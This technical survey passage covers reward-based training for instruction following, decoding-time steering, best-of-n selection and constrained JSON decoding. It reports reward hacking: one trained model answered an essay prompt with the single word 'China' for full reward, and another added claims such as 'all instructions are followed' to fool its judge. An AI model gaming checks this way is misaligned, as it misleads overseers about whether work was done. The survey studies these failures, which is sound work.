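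Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model. A response that earned a reward from the checking programs received an extra point if the reward model also scored it highly, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored the AlpacaEval win rate to 31.6%. However, the IFBench score was only 30%, so the gain on new constraints shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5, though the researchers describe the loss in instruction following as slight. Other settings also differed between the two runs, which may explain part of the change in scores.

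Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the programs leave out. For a request x, constraints c and response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) + constant

The programs measure only the first term, whether the response satisfies the constraints. The second term is how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. "£60." is an unlikely reply to a request for a product description, so this term should count against it.

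Rewarding the second term directly failed, because the most predictable text is often repetitive. The average response from Qwen3-1.7B grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The researchers' method, CALIF, gives a small bonus to responses whose likelihood falls within a normal range. The lower limit comes from the original model's response to the full prompt, and the upper limit comes from its response to the request alone. Responses above the upper limit get no reward.

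Across the five setups, CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.6% and left the quality rating at 4.6. Its IFBench gain was a little under half of the gain from rewarding constraints alone. A stronger KL penalty also protected quality in Qwen3-1.7B, but the IFBench score rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

### Putting content requirements in the reward

A developer can also check whether the model did the task itself. In October 2026, Goldstein and colleagues published a training set, LIFT-Train, alongside their document-writing benchmark. A prompt in the set might require the history section of a document about ice hockey to be in German, to use the word "tournament" at least three times and to explain how the world championships began. Programs check the first two requirements and a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, checks the third, with all three counting towards the same reward.

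Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received 180 steps of GRPO training, one on LIFT-Train and the other on IFTrain, where the reward depends only on constraints that programs can check.

| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
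| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

On a separate set of validation prompts, the IFTrain model's median response length fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. One task was to write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution without using any word more than four times. The model's whole response was "China", which earned the full reward.

Short responses have an advantage because they have fewer chances to break a rule. If each word has a 1% chance of violating a ban, a 114-word response passes 32% of the time and an 18-word response passes 83% of the time. Nothing offsets this advantage when the reward ignores whether the response does the task. Adding a content requirement would offset it, because a one-word response such as "China" can't explain how a revolution began.

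The median response length of the model trained on LIFT-Train stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. None of its high-scoring responses had fewer than 30 words, whereas 38% of the IFTrain model's responses were high-scoring and under 30 words by step 390.

LIFT-Train asks for whole documents, so its longer responses are partly due to the prompts. To make the datasets more comparable, Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version without outlines, in which the constraints applied to the whole text, as in IFTrain. Response length did not collapse with this version either. The datasets still differed in topic, but the content requirements are the most likely reason training went better.

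The evidence that LIFT-Train teaches a general skill is much weaker. The score on its own benchmark nearly doubled, but that benchmark uses the same scoring method as the reward, including the same judge. The judge often misses violations, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its mistakes. The other four scores rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points. On AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 prompts, sampling error is roughly one point, so the rise of 0.9 is not a clear improvement. LIFT-Train avoided the damage that IFTrain did, at least in this model, but did not make the model much better at following other kinds of instructions.

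### Combining programs with a judge

A different mixture of programs and a judge produced larger gains on outside tests. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge everything else, such as style. The reward for each response was the average of a 0-or-1 score from the programs and another from the judge. The training set had 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

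They also trained versions with parts of the reward removed or changed. All versions started from the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B. Multi-IF tests multi-turn conversations, and the scores here are for the third turn. CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
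| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B, with program-checked constraints ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Programs and Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

When only programs checked the outputs, the CFBench score fell below its starting value. About 78% of the constraints in the training set needed a judge model, so this version received no reward for meeting most of them. Qwen2.5-72B worked less well as the judge than QwQ-32B, despite having more than twice as many parameters, perhaps because the judge had to assess several constraints at once and QwQ-32B could reason through them first.

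Unlike Pyatkin and colleagues' model, this one also improved at general requests, with its AlpacaEval win rate rising from 7.9% to 22.0%. But it started from a weaker model, so it had more room to improve. The win rate of a second model that Peng and colleagues trained fell from 16.6% to 15.5%.

Much of the improvement probably came from the models more often giving correct responses they could already write. Before this training, allowing 64 attempts instead of one raised the share of IFEval prompts with at least one fully correct response by more than 20 points. Training with the combined reward raised Tülu's single-attempt score by 16 points.

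### Lists of criteria written by experts

A rubric breaks a request into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response recommends five to eight hikes and whether it lists them from shortest to longest. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 prompts with a rubric for each. The prompts cover complicated single requests, instructions from earlier in a conversation and rules in the system prompt. A response succeeds only if it meets every criterion in its rubric.

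The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, also trained Llama 4 Maverick to judge responses against rubrics. Experts marked whether responses met each criterion and explained why. The model first learned to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts. It then judged responses to about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of its judgements that matched the experts'. Its F1 score, which falls when a judge accepts bad responses or rejects good ones, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training.

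He and colleagues then used the judge to train another copy of Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions. Its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, with the largest gain on system prompts. Its score on MultiChallenge, a conversation test from outside the project, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, while its IFEval score hardly changed. o3-mini graded the final AdvancedIF responses, so the gain does not depend on the judge that supplied the rewards.

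In early runs, the model also learned to get undeserved credit from the training judge, for example by adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The researchers report that they solved the problem by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against self-praise and similar clutter and one against unfinished endings.

It is unclear whether a response should earn partial credit for meeting only some of the criteria. He et al. found that a model rewarded only when a response met every criterion scored 58.1%, while one rewarded for the fraction of criteria met scored 53.6%. They report 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores published for it average only 52.8%.

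Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, rewarded the fraction of criteria met and also had good results. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts with 10 to 40 expert criteria each. The model's AdvancedIF score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% and its MultiChallenge score from 41.1% to 51.2%. The training prompts had no earlier turns, yet the score for remembering instructions during a conversation nearly doubled, from 23.6% to 45.7%.

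These figures come from a single training run. Surge AI, the data company where Mehta and colleagues work, also supplied the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF. The two sets may therefore be written in similar ways, although Mehta and colleagues describe AdvancedIF as an independent test with different rubric authors. This makes the MultiChallenge result better evidence of a general improvement.

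### General skill or practice at the checks?

The gains extend beyond the exact constraints used in training, but how far depends on what the reward covers. Yoon and colleagues tested their models on three other benchmarks that use rubrics. Training with programs alone improved only 14 of 45 scores, while CALIF improved 40. On ComplexBench, programs alone raised the format score in four of the five setups and lowered the utility score in all five. Practice at checkable form therefore carried over to other requirements about form but made responses less useful.

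Rubrics cover more than automatic checks, but someone has to decide what goes in them. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Their experts therefore restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published method for training assistants, leaves optional criteria off the list because they make the reward noisier and encourage longer responses.

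Even a sensible criterion can produce the wrong reward. When Mehta and colleagues required a poem to avoid alliteration, their judge flagged the phrase "his heart", so they rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants. They test criteria by editing a response so that the correct verdict changes and checking that the judge's verdict changes too. This can expose ambiguous criteria before training starts, but not requirements that nobody thought to write down.

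## How can text be steered while it is being generated?

Decoding-time control changes how software chooses tokens while the model generates a response, without changing the model's weights. Training on a reward does change the weights, so a developer who wanted a different tone for each customer would have to train many versions of the model.

### The exact rule

Let p_0(y) be the probability that the model writes the response y to a given prompt, and let φ(y) be a score that is never negative. The goal is to sample from

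p(y) = p_0(y) φ(y) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_0(y) φ(y) over all possible responses. If φ is 1 for formal emails and 0 for all others, p is the model's own distribution restricted to formal emails. If φ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), p is the reweighted distribution that training on a reward aims for.

The model writes one token at a time, so the software needs the next-token probabilities of p. Let y_≤t be the first t tokens and y_<t the tokens before the t-th, and define

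V(y_≤t) = E[φ(y) | y_≤t]

This is the expected score of the finished response if the model carries on as usual from that point. Adding up p(y) over every response that begins with y_≤t gives p_0(y_≤t) V(y_≤t) / Z. Dividing this by the same expression for one token fewer gives the exact rule:

p(y_t | y_<t) = p_0(y_t | y_<t) × V(y_≤t) / V(y_<t)

Suppose a model begins an email with "Hi" 80% of the time and "Dear" 20% of the time. Without steering, 5% of the emails that begin with "Hi" turn out formal, as do 60% of those that begin with "Dear". So 4% of all its emails are formal and begin with "Hi" (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04), and 12% are formal and begin with "Dear" (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). Since "Dear" begins three quarters of the formal emails, software steering the model to write formally should choose "Dear" 75% of the time and "Hi" 25% of the time.

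V is hard to calculate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about 10^94 possible endings. Sampling endings takes less computation but is still slow. Trying 10 endings for each of 200 candidate tokens, at every step of a 100-token response, would require generating about 10 million tokens.

If φ is a pass-or-fail check, the software can avoid computing V by generating whole responses until one passes. This method, called rejection sampling, is exact, but it takes an average of 20 attempts when 5% of responses pass and 1,000 when 0.1% pass. Practical methods that steer token by token therefore approximate V or replace it with something easier to compute.

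### Early approximations

In *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), a small classifier estimates the probability that the text has an attribute a, such as a positive tone. The method, PPLM, changes the stored activations H from earlier tokens to raise that probability:

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇ log P(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log P(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and α and γ set the size of the step. The software repeats the step 3 to 10 times before generating each token. It also keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones, because the text would otherwise stop making sense.

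Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model from 2019. Human judges found that 11.1% of ordinary texts were on the requested topic, compared with 46.9% of texts generated with PPLM. Generating several ordinary texts and keeping the one with the best score raised the share to only 15.8%. For sentiment, this selection method worked about as well as PPLM (41.5% against 39.6%), because the model already wrote text with the requested sentiment more often than text on the requested topic. Combining selection with PPLM raised the sentiment figure to 73.7%.

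PPLM's classifier looks only one token ahead. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, instead trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have the attribute. If φ is 1 for texts with attribute a and 0 for the rest, V is exactly this probability, and the rule becomes

p(y_t | y_<t, a) ∝ p_0(y_t | y_<t) P(a | y_≤t)

FUDGE trains its classifier on the beginnings of texts, giving each one the label of the complete text. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first line, with a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for both PPLM and ordinary GPT-2. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable instead of too early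 in the line.

Yang and Klein caution that FUDGE can't guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute, because its classifier makes mistakes and FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens. Grammar scores also fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two more language models instead of a classifier. They trained an "expert" on text with the desired quality and an "anti-expert" on text without it, and combined the three models' logits:

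z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

This multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α. If the two extra models were perfect, P⁺/P⁻ would be the factor by which a token changes the odds of the desired quality. The exact rule uses the factor by which the token changes the quality's probability, which is nearly the same when the quality is rare.

According to an automatic classifier, ordinary GPT-2 had a 52.0% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 continuations, and DExperts lowered this to 12.8%. Human judges who compared single continuations saw a smaller difference. They rated DExperts as less toxic only 10% more often than they rated GPT-2 as less toxic.

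### Learned values and guidance

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended FUDGE's approach from yes-or-no attributes to any reward. They trained a network to estimate V_r, the average reward of the responses that could follow an unfinished text, and sampled from

p(y_t | y_<t) ∝ p_0(y_t | y_<t) exp(λ V_r(y_≤t))

where λ sets the strength of control. This is the best rule for the token-by-token objective they chose, but it differs from the exact rule above, which averages exp(λr) instead of r. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average reward is the same, so controlled decoding gives both the same boost. With λ = 5, the exact rule boosts the second about six times as much (74.7 against 12.2), because only that token can lead to the highest reward.

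In tests with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, controlling each token barely improved the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses. Controlling short blocks of text worked better. This version samples several blocks, keeps the one with the highest estimated value and continues from there. When the reward was response length, choosing among 6 blocks at a time worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses. For helpfulness, choosing among blocks improved substantially on the ordinary model but did not match choosing among complete responses.

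Steering for helpfulness also made responses longer. The researchers removed this side effect by subtracting a reward for length, which reduced the gain in helpfulness, but they could adjust the balance without retraining anything.

Classifier-free guidance needs no extra model. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, borrowed it from image generation. The software runs the same model with the prompt c and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

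log p̂(y_t) = log p_0(y_t | y_<t) + γ [log p_0(y_t | y_<t, c) − log p_0(y_t | y_<t)]

Guidance at γ = 1 is the same as ordinary generation. Suppose there are two candidate words, and the prompt raises the probability of the first from 0.1 to 0.4. Guidance at γ = 1.5 raises it to 0.62, and γ = 3 raises it to 0.96.

With γ = 1.5, the accuracy of LLaMA-7B on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. However, its score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. Mild guidance also helped two larger models with maths problems, while strong guidance made them less accurate. Guidance nearly doubles the computation, and Sanchez and colleagues estimate that it helps about as much as doubling the model's size.

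### Do these methods help newer models?

The results so far are dated because they all come from models released by 2023. GPT-2 often failed to stay on a given topic, whereas the newer models in the ComplexIF test usually followed instructions about tone and audience from the prompt alone. Decoding-time control therefore has less to fix, and is unlikely to produce gains as large as PPLM's for ordinary requests to a current assistant.

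Work on newer models mostly refines the same ideas. Contrastive decoding subtracts a weak model's logits from a strong model's. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the weak model with the strong model's own predictions from earlier steps. It reports better results than ordinary decoding and standard contrastive decoding in maths, coding and instruction following.

In *C³TG*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) address how to control qualities that interfere with one another. Their system adjusts token probabilities using whichever of 17 attribute classifiers it needs, then revises the text repeatedly to resolve conflicts. They report more accurate control and more fluent text than earlier methods.

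Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, change the reward instead of the decoding method. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the slanted answer earns a reward of 1 and the neutral answer 2, with β = 1, the optimal policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, but changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises this to 69%. They prove that if rewards must stay between 0 and a maximum B, the best choice is to give B to every response above a certain quality and 0 to the rest.

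Adding this step to existing decoding methods gave average win-or-tie rates above 66% against every alternative, with GPT-4 as judge. Counting ties as successes may overstate the advantage.

Computation time remains a problem. Diffusion language models, a newer type, fill in blanks across a whole text instead of writing from left to right. *FastGuide* (2026) reports that when a reward guides such a model, computing the guidance takes up most of the running time. It saves time by using one guidance computation for several tokens.

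### Choosing the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling avoids estimating the value of unfinished text. The software generates n complete responses, scores them and keeps the best. If each response is acceptable with probability p and the scorer always recognises an acceptable one, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 32, this is 81%. With p = 0.1%, 32 attempts succeed only 3% of the time.

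An average success rate can make the method look better than it is. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of its prompts and never on the other half. Its average is also 5%, but taking the best of 32 attempts succeeds on only 48% of prompts. This may be one reason retries helped less than expected in Vasileva's test of multiple constraints.

When the score is simply pass or fail, any passing response that the software returns is an exact sample from p. When scores vary, the method depends only on their order. If a response scores higher than a fraction u of what the model usually writes, best-of-n makes it about n u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

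log n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. If a model can write only two responses, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is, but the formula gives 2.50 for n = 32. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice.

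Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected response beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time by the scorer's measure, or 97% for n = 32. The limit on the divergence grows slowly with n, reaching only 12.8 for a million responses. They note that best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off between quality and divergence than reinforcement learning.

Choosing among 32 responses of 500 tokens each takes extra computation, because the model must generate 16,000 tokens and the scorer must run 32 times. The user also sees nothing until every response is complete, whereas selecting block by block lets the software show each block as soon as it is chosen. Developers can move some of the computation into training by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses, as Meta did for Llama 2.

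### When the scorer is wrong

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every response correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n. With a flawed scorer, generating more responses can make the result worse.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show why. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect responses have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The highest incorrect score catches up at roughly

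n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the mean scores differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for incorrect ones, n* is about 7. Reducing the standard deviation for incorrect responses to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. A small change in how often the scorer badly overrates an incorrect response can therefore matter more than a change in its average accuracy. The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores how many of the responses are correct.

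Even when accuracy keeps improving with an imperfect scorer, it improves more slowly than the formula for a perfect scorer suggests. If scores are normally distributed, the failure rate shrinks roughly as a power of n, rather than exponentially as it would with a perfect scorer.

In practice, nobody knows which responses are correct. Yano and colleagues therefore fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean describes the correct responses. They stop sampling when they estimate that more responses would make the result worse. The rule would fail if wrong answers scored higher than correct ones on average.

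*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies two other patterns. In one, quality falls from the start, and in the other, it falls before it improves. The paper proposes balancing the score against staying close to the model's usual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the selection more pessimistic without changing the reward model.

### A limit on next-token prediction

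For some targets, a good approximation of V may be infeasible to compute. Suppose the prompt is a logical formula with true-or-false variables, and the response must assign them values that make the formula true. A program can check any response quickly, but applying the exact rule requires knowing what share of the remaining assignments would work. Even finding out whether that share is zero means solving the satisfiability problem, and no known method does that quickly in every case.

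Chu-Cheng Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that some distributions assign each complete text a score that is quick to compute, yet have next-token probabilities that no compact model can compute quickly, however much it is trained. "Compact" and "quickly" mean that the model's size and its computing time per token grow no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The proof relies on a widely believed assumption, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

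Reasoning before answering helps because it lets a model do more computation before the first token of the answer and work in a different order. When asked to write both a formula and its solution, for example, the model can choose the solution first in its reasoning trace and then build a formula that fits. Lin and colleagues show that hidden intermediate text lets models overcome their limit but makes the probability of a given response hard to calculate.

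If the user supplies the formula, longer reasoning can still help, but the amount of reasoning needed may grow quickly with the number of variables. Testing every assignment takes about a million checks for 20 variables and about 10^30 for 100. Under the same assumption, no reasoning trace of practical length can solve every large formula. Most writing requests are far easier than these worst cases, so this limit rarely explains why a model misses a word count or a tone.

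### The case for feedback at run time

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that training cannot anticipate every context, so they propose adding a sensor that measures some quality of the text as the model writes, and an actuator that corrects the model when the measurement leaves an acceptable range. They call ordinary token-by-token generation "open-loop" because nothing in it corrects an early mistake based on how the whole text turns out.

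Training can't list every context, but it doesn't need to, because a prompt already gives the model information about the current user and task, and trained models can generalise, as Pyatkin and colleagues' model did to unfamiliar types of constraint. But models aren't guaranteed to generalise, so Amo Alonso and Pavone have a stronger case when they say that training alone cannot certify a model's behaviour.

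Feedback has the same weakness when it relies on a trained classifier to measure the text, because the classifier's training data can't cover every context. In best-of-n, for example, choosing more aggressively by a flawed score can lower quality. Feedback works best when software can measure the target exactly and reject bad corrections, as in Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues' system for adjusting reading difficulty. Only telling models their scores, as Cheng and colleagues did with formality, was much less reliable.

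The controller may need training as well. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trains a small network to choose the sampling settings for each token, based on the model's internal state and the number of tokens left. A simple version of this training was unstable, and the method worked only after several adjustments.

Amo Alonso and Pavone also acknowledge that researchers have designed and tested run-time controllers one at a time, so a change to the prompt may shift another controller's target, and that controllers use computing power the model also needs. Their argument gives good support for adding feedback to a trained model, especially for measurable requirements, but weaker support for relying on feedback instead of training.

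### What each method needs from the model

Many commercial services hide the token probabilities that most of these methods use. When Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to a version of GPT-3 in 2021, OpenAI's interface supplied probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. That was enough to cut the chance of toxic text from 51.5% to 11.1%, but DExperts cannot be used with a service that supplies no probabilities.

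| Method | What it needs from the model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Activations and gradients | 3 to 10 updates per token |
| FUDGE | Token probabilities | A small classifier for up to 200 candidates per token |
| DExperts | Token probabilities | Two more models |
| Controlled decoding, by token | Token probabilities | A value model |
| Controlled decoding, by block | Continuations of unfinished text | K candidates per block and a value model |
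| Classifier-free guidance | Token probabilities with and without the prompt | Nearly double |
| Best-of-n | Complete responses | n responses and n scores |

Methods that combine one model's probabilities with another model's output require both models to divide text into the same tokens, which makes it harder to mix models from different developers. Best-of-n needs only finished text, so customers can use it with any service if they have a reliable scorer and can pay for the extra responses.

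## What can enforced output formats guarantee?

Programs that read a model's output often need it in an exact format. A shop's website might use product data in JSON, with each value under a named field, and one missing quotation mark can make the data unreadable. A model prompted to write JSON may still make formatting mistakes. Constrained decoding prevents them by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format.

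### One small object, token by token

Suppose the shop wants an object with one field, a whole-number price, such as `{"price":60}`. The developer describes the fields and their types in a schema. Before the model starts writing, software compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states that each have rules for which characters can come next. If the format allows objects inside other objects, the automaton also needs a stack to track the open brackets.

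Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The software finds every token that could continue the text from the current state.
2. The model calculates its usual probabilities, and the software sets those of all other tokens to zero.
3. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws a token.
4. The automaton moves to its next state, and the loop repeats until the software draws the end marker.

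If m(v) is 1 for an allowed token v and 0 for a blocked one, the new probabilities are

q(y_t | y_<t) = p_0(y_t | y_<t) m(y_t) / Σ_v p_0(v | y_<t) m(v)

Researchers call this masking. For the price object, it might go like this:

| Text so far | Allowed next | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` or `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `price`, or a shorter start such as `p` | `price` |
| `{"price` | `"` or `":` | `":` |
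| `{"price":` | Digits or a minus sign | `60` |
| `{"price":60` | More digits or `}` | `}` |
| `{"price":60}` | Only the end marker | End marker |

The model's tokens don't match the parts of the grammar. For example, the token `{"` contains the opening bracket and the start of the field name, and `":` contains the end of the name and the colon. The software enforcing the grammar therefore has to determine which sequences of grammar parts each token could belong to. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a tool that saves time by calculating in advance only the sequences that the model's tokens can produce.

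Suppose that, after the colon, the model gives "£" a probability of 50%, "60" 30%, "65" 10% and "about" 10%. The software blocks "£" and "about", which raises "60" to 75% and "65" to 25%. Either number produces a valid object, but the procedure doesn't check whether it is the lamp's actual price.

### Valid form and correct content

If the software enforces the whole schema correctly and the model reaches the end marker, the output will have a valid form. But the model could keep adding words to a description until it hits the token limit, leaving the object without its closing bracket. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) compared several methods of constrained decoding on JSON tasks with three models, and only the paper's own method produced valid output every time.

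Valid form also doesn't make the content correct. *STAGE* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, with reasoning off, on turning source texts into JSON. Enforcing the schema raised the share of outputs that fitted it from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the values fell from 69.1% to 66.9%. The test excluded 53 of the 851 schemas because the software could not compile them, so some outputs were invalid even though the software had accepted their schemas.

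A schema can rule out some wrong answers, for instance by limiting a colour field to a fixed list. But if the right colour isn't on the list, the model has to choose a wrong one, so it helps to include a value such as "unknown".

### Coverage and speed

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software projects, and tested several constrained decoding programs, called engines. The first three columns below give the share of all schemas for which an engine produced valid output. Medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields and hard ones 100 to 500. The last column counts only the hard schemas that the engine accepted.

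| Engine | Function calls | Medium schemas | Hard schemas | Hard schemas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 90% | 38% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's own model and the others ran with Llama 3.2 1B, so the rows are not fully comparable. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the hard schemas but produced valid output for every schema it accepted. Outlines did badly mainly because it timed out.

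Some engines accept a schema without enforcing all of it. On an official set of tests covering 45 categories of JSON schema features, XGrammar allowed invalid output for at least one test in 38 categories, compared with 1 for Guidance. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with 3 for XGrammar. A developer who needs valid output should therefore check it after generation.

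Geng and colleagues released the test through the Guidance project in January 2025. In 2026, the structured-generation software company .txt ran its own test on 5,047 schemas. It reports no provable errors for its own engine and millions for XGrammar and Guidance's engine. In both tests, an engine connected to the testers came first, so neither test settles which engine is best.

Enforcing a format can save time. On easy schemas, Llama 3.1 8B took 15.8 milliseconds per token without constraints and 7.4 with the Guidance engine, which inserts text directly when the schema allows only one continuation, such as a field name. The other engines tested were slower than unconstrained generation, at 27.2 milliseconds for llama.cpp and 39.8 for Outlines.

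Newer engines add little delay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured a slowdown of 1.05 to 1.27 times for JSON in vLLM, a program for running language models. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no overall delay, even when the required format changes partway through a response, as when a model starts to call a tool.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Suppose the shop's colour field allows only "blush" and "teal", and the model has to describe a blue-green lamp. It starts with "bl" 90% of the time, almost always to write "blue", and only 1% of those attempts end in "blush". It starts with "te" the other 10% of the time, and 90% of those attempts end in "teal".

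Without constraints, the model would write "blush" in 0.9% of responses (0.9 × 0.01) and "teal" in 9% (0.1 × 0.9). "Blush" should therefore make up 0.9 / 9.9, or about 9%, of valid responses. But masking allows "bl" because a valid word begins with it, so the model still chooses "bl" 90% of the time. Each time, it can only finish the word as "blush", and the website lists a blue-green lamp as pink.

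The exact next-token rule avoids this by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will be valid. Masking replaces that chance with 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however unlikely.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in a real model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, Mixtral 8x7B complied about 90% of the time. Under an enforced grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1, compliance fell to 30%, because starting with 0 forced the model to write 00000.

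The distortion is small when the model would nearly always produce the right format without enforcement, because almost every likely token then leads to a valid ending. It therefore helps to describe the format in the prompt as well as enforce it.

### Sampling from the right distribution

Grammar-aligned decoding is designed to produce valid outputs in the same proportions as rejection sampling, but with fewer rejected attempts. In the lamp example, rejection sampling would take about ten attempts per valid response, and for a long program in an unfamiliar format it could take too many to be practical.

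Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses earlier responses to adjust the probabilities for later ones. It begins with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes at each step. After it writes "blush" once, its records show that "bl" leads to a valid ending only 1% of the time. For the next response, it gives "bl" a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "te" a weight of 0.1, so the chance of "bl" falls to 8.3%. Once it has also written "teal", the chance of "bl" rises to the correct value, 9.1%.

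Real grammars have far more branches to explore. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 responses per problem from Mistral-7B. On one programming problem, ASAp gave the right solution 1,588 times, compared with 12 for masking. On another, ASAp gave it only 69 times, compared with 363 for masking, and was still far from the target distribution at the end. After an error, ASAp starts again from the beginning, while masking goes back only one token. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) offers a compromise that usually goes back to a recent point where the model was uncertain.

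In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) do the learning before generation. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unconstrained responses and train a small model to predict, from the automaton's state and the next token, whether the finished text will be valid. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction, much as FUDGE does with its classifier.

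On 14 grammars for a programming task, a simple version of the new method took 2.5 seconds per response, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On 12 of the 14, it matched the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs at least as well as masking did. With a full grammar for SQL, a language for querying databases, ASAp took about 84 minutes per response, while the new method took 3 to 4 seconds. The researchers measured how closely outputs matched the model's probabilities, not whether the answers were correct. The method would also work poorly for a format that the model almost never produces unaided, because few of the training responses would be valid.

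Another option is to train the model with the grammar enforced. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this using rewards, so that the model learns to write good responses despite the mask.

### Several partial texts at once

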